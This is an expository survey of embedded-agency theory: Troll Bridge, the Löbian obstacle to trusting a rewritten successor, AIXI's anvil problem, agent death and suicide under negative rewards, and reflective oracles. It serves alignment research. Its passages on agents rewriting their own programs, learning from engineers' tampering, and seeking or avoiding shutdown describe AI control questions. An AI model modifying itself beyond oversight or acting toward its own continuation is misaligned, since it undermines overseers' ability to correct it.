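It is natural to reply that no real agent is certain what it will do. An agent that uses probabilities can compare actions by asking how likely each outcome $B$ is, given that it takes action $A$:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is sure that it won't take the action, this is 0/0. A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it turns right, it is probably broken, and a broken agent will do badly at everything else too. So it keeps turning left, no matter how good the road on the right is.

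The agent could collect evidence by exploring, which means occasionally taking a random action. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is a milder form of Nesov's rule, in which the agent takes a different action if it becomes too sure which one it will take.

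Exploration can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A theft that the agent commits at random may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as a freak event. The agent would learn from its random thefts that stealing is profitable, even though it won't get the job if its program makes it steal routinely.

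### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which an agent that defies proofs about itself runs into a new Löbian failure. *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, the reason counts as bad if arithmetic, the system in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

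The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff. This has the effect of Nesov's rule, since an agent that could prove it will not cross could prove any payoff at all for crossing. It can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10.
2. Staying off the bridge provably yields 0, so the agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
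3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.

So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent stays off the bridge.

That decision is defensible, since the agent acts only on proofs and cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. One reader found the reasoning sane because, to cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply in *Troll Bridge* is that a chess player should not reject a move on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and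 a bad player would go on to lose. The player has to work out where the move leads before calling it bad.

The failure is harder to defend when the agent reasons with probabilities. Suppose the agent crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and otherwise chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, staying off the bridge if the payoffs are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. If the agent put the risk of an explosion at one in a million, the expected payoff of crossing would be about 9.99998, and the agent clearly ought to cross.

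But Löb's theorem applies again. If it is provable that crossing yields −10, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so it could cross only because of the zero-probability rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Crossing therefore provably yields −10, and the agent does not cross. It would do the same if the explosion yielded only −0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain instead of weighing the risk.

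*Troll Bridge* also considers an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and still stop once it finds the Löbian proof. A simple reinforcement learner, which never reasons about proofs, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

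Agents of this kind are vulnerable to spurious proofs unless they use a rule like Nesov's, but that rule makes them fail the troll bridge problem. *Troll Bridge* leaves open whether the problem is too hard to be a fair test. The scenario is unlikely to occur, but it still counts against the rule as a general account of what an agent would get from the actions it doesn't take.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

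Löb's theorem also causes difficulties for an agent that is deciding whether to replace itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with three parts. A fallback policy gives a safe default, such as doing nothing. A suggester, which may be clever but is not fully trusted, proposes a different action, along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

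In this model, an action includes the agent's next internal state. Leaving its program unchanged is therefore an option that the agent has to justify, like any other.

Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has the same three parts. The expected utility of this is

$$EU = p_* u_* + \sum_{o} p(o)\, EU'(o, \pi'(o))$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability that the successor observes $o$, $\pi'(o)$ is the action it then takes, and $EU'$ is the expected utility of that action. The first term covers the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so the next step is not an observation followed by an action. This case has probability $p_*$ and utility $u_*$.

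Assume the agent can prove that the successor's fallback policy is at least as good as its own. It still has to prove that whatever the successor does is at least as good as the successor's fallback. It cannot check each future choice, since it may not know what the successor will think of. But it can read the successor's program and see that the successor departs from its fallback only when it has proved that the alternative is no worse. The only missing premise is that whatever the successor proves is true.

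If the successor uses the same system of proof, $T$, the agent needs to prove in $T$ that $\Box P \rightarrow P$ (if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true) for every relevant $P$. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if $T$ already proves every such $P$. These include the claim that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent that relies on ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot approve even an identical successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, a well-known design for a program that rewrites itself.

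Getting round the obstacle by simply telling the agent to trust itself leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation. An agent that trusts its successor reasons that, at the next step, the successor will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them presses the button.

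An agent that relies on ZFC cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the paradox because of the obstacle, and that any fix for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is for each successor to use a weaker system than its predecessor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, let $T_1$ be ZFC plus the assumption that what $T_0$ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can trust a successor that uses $T_6$. But after seven rewrites it has reached $T_0$ and cannot justify another in this way. A longer list of systems allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

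Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each one trusts the next, so the agent never runs out of systems. The trust covers only statements that something holds at every step, where a program can check each step separately. One example is the statement that, for every $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world up to time $t$. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put expected utility into this form, provided the agent discounts later rewards and everything involved is computable. "The button will be pressed eventually" does not have this form, because no finite wait can refute it. The sequence therefore lets the agent trust its successors to keep avoiding a disaster, but not to do something at an unspecified time.

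*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the agent already has the trust it needs. To act on any proof, it must believe that its logic is sound, even though it cannot prove this within the logic. It can extend the same belief to proofs that other agents give it. This is reasonable when the agent already has the proof, but a successor's proofs do not exist yet, so the agent has to believe in advance that they will all be correct. If it bases decisions on that belief, it again seems free to leave pressing the button to its successor.

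Another approach is to replace proof with probability. An early system by Paul Christiano and colleagues suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. According to the forum page *Löb's theorem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published much of this work, concentrated on the obstacle from about 2011 to 2016. The obstacle became less central after the invention of logical induction.

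### Self-trust in agents that use probabilities

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with several theorems about when an agent that maximises expected utility does not want to modify itself.

The simplest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on the agent's effective behaviour, and not on whether the agent modified itself to produce it, then every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modification. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust itself at a different time.

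A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and it may have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, knowing which occasion it is but not what it pressed on the other. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. If on each occasion it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red on the other, pressing red is worth 4.50 dollars on average and pressing green is worth 1. It therefore presses red both times and gets 5 dollars, when a program that always pressed green would have earned it 10.

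Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this second kind does not strictly prefer to modify itself, assuming that such failures of coordination do not arise and that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. The agent doesn't have to predict its later actions, but it must know that it will choose them by maximising expected utility, and it must rate them at least as highly as it would if it knew what they were. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it is a strong assumption.

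The theorem avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent trusts its future choices without proving that its own logic is sound. But it shows only that the agent has no reason to change. Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent that could recognise and adopt a safe improvement, which is harder.

The theorem also requires the agent to have reliable expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues hope to obtain these from logical induction, whose probabilities become more coherent as it computes for longer. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent is supposed to act on the commitments it would have made at the start. They suggest further conditions on the probabilities to deal with this and conjecture that a more realistic theorem will follow, but have not proved one.

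## What fails when an agent inside the machine models itself as outside it

An agent that looks for proofs about its own program at least includes that program in what it reasons about. AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior, has hypotheses only about what lies beyond its sensor and motor. Suppose we run it on a much larger version of machine C. If that machine were an ordinary computer, it could run only AIXItl, the version limited to programs of $l$ bits and $t$ steps. Running AIXI itself would take an imaginary device that computes the uncomputable, but both agents would be wrong about the machine in the same ways.

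AIXI's rule takes a maximum over every future action, so it values each action on the assumption that it will choose the best action in every later cycle. That assumption holds only while the machine keeps running AIXI. Suppose that turning the motor earns 1 per cycle, and that pulling a lever earns 3 but also drags a magnet across the tape, leaving a program that does nothing. With ten cycles left, AIXI might value turning the motor at 10 and pulling the lever at $3 + 9 = 12$, where the 9 comes from turning the motor in the remaining cycles. It therefore pulls the lever, but earns only 3 in total because the program left on the tape never turns the motor.

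AIXI's list does include environments in which the motor ignores all commands once someone has pulled the lever. Under such a hypothesis the lever is worth only 3, which is correct. But until someone pulls it, the simpler hypothesis that the motor will keep obeying fits the percepts equally well, and it usually has more weight.

### The anvil problem

The best-known version of this mistake is the anvil problem. Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, quotes a 2008 comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that both agents would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computation.

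More knowledge of its hardware would not obviously help AIXI. It could point a camera at its memory cells and learn to predict exactly what the camera will show after a blow, but it would still calculate as if damage to the cells could not corrupt its memories. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that this happens because all of AIXI's hypotheses concern its own inputs and their possible causes, so none directly represents a world that goes on without it.

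AIXI can, in a sense, represent an end to its percepts, since some programs on its list stop printing after a while. Bensinger replies that such a program describes everything coming to an end, AIXI included, rather than a world in which AIXI is missing. That difference may not matter to an agent that cares only about its rewards, but it does matter whether AIXI would expect its percepts to end when the anvil falls.

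### Games that require a change of program

Nate Soares devised a game that AIXItl cannot win without changing its program. A robot that runs AIXItl carries goods worth \$1, and a trader carries goods worth \$100. The trader will hand over its goods if the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a program, written in a prescribed form, that drops the robot's goods and then waits for a turn. A short fixed program can win, but AIXItl can write only to its output register, and the other registers hold AIXItl itself, so it never gets the \$100 however often it plays.

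In a second game, the partner can't read the robot's memory but can detect heat from its machine. Both players get 2 points if they cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting its partner, but working out how takes a long calculation, which warms the machine. If the partner detects the heat, it defects and both get 1. A sensible player would stop calculating and take the 2. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every move, so it always looks as if it is about to exploit its partner. The partner therefore defects, and AIXItl gets 1.

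One objection is that the wiring is at fault. A robot with no command for moving right would also lose games that require it to move right, however intelligent its program was. We could connect AIXItl's output to the registers that hold its program, but then its first action would replace AIXItl with something else. AIXItl starts with no knowledge of which programs work, so the replacement would almost certainly be useless. The theorems about AIXItl would also stop applying after the first step, because they assume that the agent remains AIXItl.

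A more careful design keeps AIXItl in a protected backup. AIXItl writes a program for the rest of the machine, in a language in which every program halts, and the machine runs it and then reloads the backup. To AIXItl, each program is just a complicated action, and it could learn which ones win the trader's goods. This seems to solve the first game, but it doesn't solve the second, because AIXItl still has to calculate between moves. AIXItl also still doesn't understand its own position. It can rewrite most of the machine, but it has no reason to expect that a magnet near the backup would change how it chooses.

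### Whether experience could teach it

Hutter's reply to the anvil problem is to train the agent. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a person watching AIXI and reducing its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so it could learn to avoid a wide range of similar actions. But it would avoid them because they lower its reward, and it might not avoid a danger that looked nothing like the ones in training.

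A commenter on Bensinger's essay pointed out that children make this kind of mistake too, and survive because their parents watch them. Any agent that learns by trial and error can be ruined by an error it cannot undo. Bensinger agreed that an agent needs experience as well as the right kind of self-model, and said the key question is whether AIXI ever learns to avoid these mistakes.

Another commenter argued that AIXI would learn nothing about death from watching an identical twin be destroyed, because its own percepts would continue and the sight would be just another one. A second imagined several copies of AIXItl that can read one another's percepts. If an anvil lands on one copy and the others then read garbage from it, they might conclude that anvils are bad for machines like themselves. The same objection seems to apply, since the survivors' percepts continue. A third spread a single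 agent over several machines in different cities. Each time a machine is destroyed, the agent loses its sensor and motor there. It could learn this without dying, and expect to lose all its sensors and motors if the last machine were destroyed.

Spreading the agent out seems the stronger proposal, because the agent experiences the damage through its own channels. It still has to generalise from losing some channels to losing all of them, but simple hypotheses generalise this way. It doesn't need to learn that the machines are doing its thinking.

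Fox also mentions an argument that redefining AIXI's behaviour after actions it would not have chosen may solve the problem in practice. If engineers interfere with the hardware so that AIXI's motor turns when AIXI chose to stop it, AIXI as usually defined accepts "turn" as its past action, as if someone else had briefly taken over the controls. The revised agent ignores this record and works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at every earlier step. If it also sees its motor, it finds that the movement differed from its choice and can learn what kinds of interference cause the difference.

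Let $f$ be a computable rule for how the interference changes actions, $\mu$ the room, and $\mu_f$ the room with the interference counted as part of it. If $\pi$ is ordinary AIXI and $\pi'$ is the revised version, then

$$V_\mu^{f\circ\pi'} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}$$

The left side is the value the revised agent gets when $f$ alters its actions. The right side is the value ordinary AIXI gets when its commands go through intact but the room responds as if $f$ had altered them. So the revised agent treats interference as part of its surroundings. If the engineers first tamper with it harmlessly, it may infer that an anvil would interfere permanently. This reply is the most precise, but it covers only computable interference with actions. It does not show that the agent would recognise the value of a faster processor, and it depends on somebody tampering safely before the agent tries the anvil.

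### Why AIXI is not on its own list

No amount of training can give AIXI an exact hypothesis about itself. Its hypotheses are limited to environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program's estimates only rise towards the right value, although nobody may know at any stage how close they are.

Choosing the best action is harder. Suppose the estimates so far are 0.4 for turning the motor and 0.3 for stopping it. Turning looks better, but the estimate for stopping might later rise to 0.5, and no general method can tell when it has stopped rising. A program can settle on a nearly optimal action after changing its answer finitely many times, without ever detecting that it has settled. Choosing the exactly optimal action may be harder still. So an environment containing AIXI would need more computing power than any environment on the list has.

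AIXItl is computable, but has a similar problem. It needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to choose an action, but considers only programs that finish within $t$ steps.

Ordinary AIXI can tolerate this because, unlike an embedded agent, it never has to predict its own actions. In their paper on failures of embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to make AIXI predict them.

### Joint AIXI

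Their agent, joint AIXI, treats the history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ as a single sequence drawn from the universal distribution. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now predicts the actions as well as the percepts. To choose an action, the agent asks what percept would follow it:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

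The weight $w_i(h_{<t}a_t)$ depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the actions, including the one under consideration. In ordinary AIXI, only the percepts change the weights.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about C's room. In the generous room, every action earns a reward of 1, and the agent turns the motor with probability 0.9. In the mean room, every action earns 0, and the agent turns the motor with probability 0.1. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from turning the motor and 0.1 from stopping it, because turning it would be evidence that the room is generous. It therefore turns the motor, although this doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would be evidence for.

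They then test the agent's predictions in about the simplest possible environment. There are two actions, 0 and 1, no observations, and a reward that copies the action. A history might read 11 00 11 11, and anyone who saw a few cycles would guess the rule. Yet Wyeth and Hutter prove, using an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence, that for some infinite sequences of actions the probability joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the true rewards tends to zero:

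$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \to 0 \quad \text{although } e_k = a_k \text{ for every } k$$

The double bar means that the expression multiplies only the probabilities of the percepts, each given the history and the latest action. This product can become very small even when each prediction is good. If the distribution assigned 0.99 to each correct reward, the product after 1,000 cycles would be about 0.00004. The theorem requires only that the predictions fall short of certainty by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

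This cannot happen to ordinary AIXI's predictions. If the copying environment has a starting weight of one in a thousand, the probability of the true rewards never drops below one in a thousand, because that environment alone contributes that much. But in joint AIXI's distribution, the copying rule occurs only in hypotheses that also predict the actions. The troublesome sequences are uncomputable, so a hypothesis with the right copying rule can keep losing weight because it predicts the actions badly.

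The probability that the true rewards lose doesn't go to the wrong rewards. It belongs to programs that print nothing further, and one can remove it by dividing each probability by the total for all possible next symbols:

$$\hat{\xi}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi(x' \mid x_{<t})}$$

If the distribution gives the right reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, the other 0.39 is missing, and this normalisation raises the right reward's probability to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation, the probability of the true next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment on AIXI's list that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

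The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI, like AIXI, lies outside its own hypothesis class, so nothing guarantees which actions it will produce. But a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it may never produce one of the bad sequences. Nobody has shown that it fails to learn the copying environment when it chooses its own actions, or that it does well in reasonable environments generally. Later agents, including those of Meulemans and colleagues, avoid the difficulty by using hypothesis classes that contain the agent.

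Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture, which takes the percept predictions of every joint hypothesis but updates the weights on percepts alone. It assigns the true percepts at least as much probability as either ordinary AIXI or joint AIXI does, up to a constant factor. Better prediction would not by itself solve the anvil problem, because joint AIXI still plans by taking the best action at every future step, and so assumes that it will still be there to act.

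### Missing probability as the chance of death

AIXI cannot simply exclude the programs that stop printing, because no algorithm can identify all of them. Its probabilities for the next percept may therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

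$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If no percept arrives, the agent has no complete history on which to base another action, so the interaction ends. Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, in which every reward is 0. The two are equivalent because missing percepts and zero rewards both add nothing to the expected total.

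Because of that zero, whether the agent avoids or seeks death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Suppose staying alive earns 0.3 per cycle and some action brings certain death, which is worth 0. An agent that knows this avoids the action. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive earns −0.7 per cycle, death is still worth 0, and the agent chooses to die. Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here death's value stays at 0 because it was never specified as a reward. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain immediate death when rewards are never negative, provided some other action has positive value, and seeks it when rewards are always negative.

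One proposal is that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before becoming more dangerous. However, a suicidal agent is itself a risk.

An agent that has to learn its environment has a further problem, because it only sees histories in which it survived. Suppose AIXI is in a room that kills it with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and it initially gives equal weight to being in this room and being in a safe but otherwise identical one. Each cycle it survives multiplies the dangerous room's relative weight by 0.9, so after 20 cycles the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the safe room. Only its death could be evidence for the dangerous room, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that if it keeps surviving, its estimate of the danger from the actions it takes tends to zero, even though the true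 danger has not changed.

AIXI may still believe that actions it hasn't taken would kill it. For example, an AIXI that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe. This agrees with *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which shows that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't. So AIXI can avoid dropping an anvil on its hardware without having any model of that hardware, but whether it does depends on its prior and on what it has learned from other actions.

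Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. A program may stop printing just because it is a poor predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation.

The choice of interpretation can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a probability of ½ that no percept arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a missing percept means death, always taking action 2 is worth

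$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the agent should play safe. If a missing percept means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, since no lower reward exists in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth $\tfrac{4}{3}$, and the agent should take it.

The two interpretations give the same values when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. The cautious rule also removes the dependence on the scale of rewards, because lowering every reward by 1 lowers the worst continuation by the same amount. But if the percept is missing because an anvil destroyed the agent, the agent that took action 2 was planning for rewards it will never receive.

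## Self-predictions that stay true

None of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI. To add one that does, we would have to predict an agent that acts on the prediction. This is impossible for a counterpredictive device, which always does something other than what was predicted. Most things that react to predictions don't always make them false. In 1954, economists found a condition under which a forecast can account for its own effect and still be right.

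### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Suppose a traffic office publishes the probability $p$ that a bridge will be jammed tomorrow. Some drivers read the forecast and change their plans. Let $g(p)$ be the true probability of a jam once they have reacted. The forecast is correct if $g(p) = p$, which makes $p$ a fixed point of $g$.

Herbert Simon argued that a correct public forecast of an election exists if the outcome depends continuously on what the forecaster publishes, and Grunberg and Modigliani made the same argument for economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). If the forecast is a single probability $p$, the true probability can be plotted as a curve against $p$, and the forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal. The true probability is at least 0 when $p = 0$ and at most 1 when $p = 1$, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal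 and ends on or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Suppose a forecast of 0 brings everyone onto the bridge and makes a jam 90% likely, and a forecast of 1 lowers the probability to 40%, with a straight line in between:

$$g(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p, \qquad p = 0.9 - 0.5p \;\Rightarrow\; 1.5p = 0.9 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.6$$

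If the office publishes 0.6, the probability of a jam is 0.6. The office could also find this number by repeatedly correcting its forecast. Starting from 0.9, it would get 0.45, then 0.675, 0.5625 and 0.61875, with each correction halving the distance from 0.6. The same method failed for the engineer who tried to outguess machine C, because the revisions alternated between 1 and 0.

More than one forecast may be correct. If depositors withdraw their money when they expect a bank to fail, a forecast that it will fail with probability $p$ might make the actual probability $g(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. Forecasts of 0, ½ and 1 are then all correct. A forecaster who knows everything about the depositors still has to choose one, and that choice affects whether the bank fails.

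A correct forecast may not exist if $g$ is not continuous. For example, if all the drivers use one app that sends them elsewhere whenever the forecast is above 0.5, $g$ might be 0.9 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.4 for higher ones, so no forecast would be correct. Votes and cars come in whole numbers, which also makes $g$ jump. Some critics held this against Simon's proof, though in a large population the jumps are usually too small to matter. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows a more serious limit for markets under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

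### Giving the contrary machine a coin

Machine C's contrary program has no correct forecast of 0 or 1, because $P = \text{not-}P$ has no such solution. The engineer could instead replace the lamp with a dial that can show any probability $p$ that the motor will turn, and give C a source of random bits. If C then turns the motor with probability $1-p$, we have $g(p) = 1 - p$, and the forecast ½ is correct because $g(½) = ½$. With the dial at ½, the motor turns about half the time over many trials, but the forecast doesn't indicate what it will do on any particular trial.

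This depends on how C responds to the dial. A different program could turn the motor whenever the dial shows less than ½ and stop it otherwise. Then $g$ jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, and every forecast is wrong again. One solution is to randomise the answer the machine receives, so that the randomness does not depend on the machine's program.

### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a device of this kind in 2015 and called it a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define it as follows. A query $(T, x, p)$ asks whether machine $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $T$ can flip coins, and it can put queries to the same oracle. Write $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x)$ for the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0 when it has access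 to oracle $O$, and $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers 1, meaning "yes". The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

When neither condition applies, the oracle can give either answer or choose at random. This happens when $p$ is exactly the probability that $T$ outputs 1. It can also happen when $T$ sometimes runs forever. For example, if $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, neither condition applies for any $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5.

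Let $T$ be a machine that has access to its own code, queries the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

1. If $r$ is below ½, $T$ outputs 1 with probability above ½. The first condition then requires $r = 1$, a contradiction.
2. If $r$ is above ½, $T$ outputs 0 with probability above ½. The second condition then requires $r = 0$, a contradiction.
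3. If $r = ½$, $T$ outputs each value with probability ½. Neither condition applies, so the answer is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. If the machine asked about a threshold of 0.7 instead, it would output 1 with probability 0.7, by the same reasoning. The machine can't predict its output by asking once to find out what it will do and again to decide, because the two answers are independent. It can know only the probability of its next output in advance.

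A machine that copies the oracle's answer allows more values of $r$. It outputs 1 with probability $r$, and $r$ can be 0, ½ or 1, the same three values as in the bank example.

### Why these oracles exist

A reflective oracle must satisfy its conditions for infinitely many machines at once, many of which query the oracle about one another. The first proof that such an oracle exists used a fixed-point argument and gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a search procedure for finding one.

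At stage $k$, the search considers only the first $k$ queries on a list of all queries, runs each machine for at most $k$ steps, and rounds the oracle's answer probabilities to multiples of $2^{-k}$. Stage 3, for example, has three queries with nine possible probabilities each, which makes 729 candidate tables. A program can check in finite time whether a table breaks either condition so far. If the table passes, the search extends it to the next stage with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, the search backtracks.

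Since a reflective oracle exists, its rounded versions pass at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search changes its table for each stage only finitely many times. The final tables converge to a reflective oracle.

This makes the oracle limit-computable, so a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the right value, though in general nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Leike and colleagues compare it to an anytime algorithm, which you can stop at any time for a provisional answer. Whether a program ever halts is also limit-computable, because a second program can run it, guess "runs forever", and change the guess if it stops.

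Reflective oracles do not solve the halting problem, however. If a machine could use any reflective oracle to decide halting, it could also compute the answers of the limit-computable one. A machine built to contradict the oracle could then compute the oracle's answer about itself and reliably do the opposite. This is impossible, because the oracle's answer about such a machine has to be a coin flip.

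### An agent on its own list

What kept AIXI off its own list was the difficulty of choosing the exactly best action. With a reflective oracle, an agent can do this without having to find out whether two actions are tied. Let $V(h, a)$ be the value of action $a$ after history $h$, and build a machine $T$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(h, \text{turn}) - V(h, \text{stop}) + 1\big)$$

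The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If turning the motor is worth 0.6 and stopping it 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent turns the motor. If the values are equal, the probability is ½ and the oracle can give either answer, since both actions are optimal.

The agent also has to predict, using a list that now contains every environment a machine with access to the oracle can compute. If such a machine might run forever, the oracle's answers assign the missing probability to the possible outputs, so the probabilities in every environment on the list add up to 1. To update the weights on these environments, the agent has to divide by the probability its mixture gave to the history so far. The mixture is also a machine with access to its own code, so it can query the oracle for this number.

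Leike and colleagues prove that the mixture is on the list and that a machine with the oracle can carry out the best policy for any environment on it, including the mixture. They assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and computable discounting with a finite total. The resulting agent is reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor first proposed in 2015. Its list also includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

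Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. It also has an anytime algorithm, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Nobody has shown as much for AIXI itself.

### Players who learn to predict one another

In game theory, an agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. As the agent updates by Bayes' rule, its predictions along the actual course of play converge to the truth. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if all players in an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth and play their best replies, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

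For a long time, researchers knew of only small classes of strategies that meet this condition. One such class, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, its best reply is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class. Adding that reply changes what the other player should believe, which changes that player's best reply, and so on.

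When machines share a reflective oracle, they can also compute the best replies to the strategies they can compute. In a game of matching pennies, for example, two copies of machine C each turn or stop their motors. The first earns 1 if the motors match, and the second earns 1 if they differ. If the first predicts that the second will turn its motor with probability above ½, it turns its own. The second predicts this and stops its motor, so the first's prediction was wrong. A prediction below ½ fails in the same way. The only consistent predictions are ½ for both. The contrary machine also got ½ from the oracle, but here the contradiction arises between two players.

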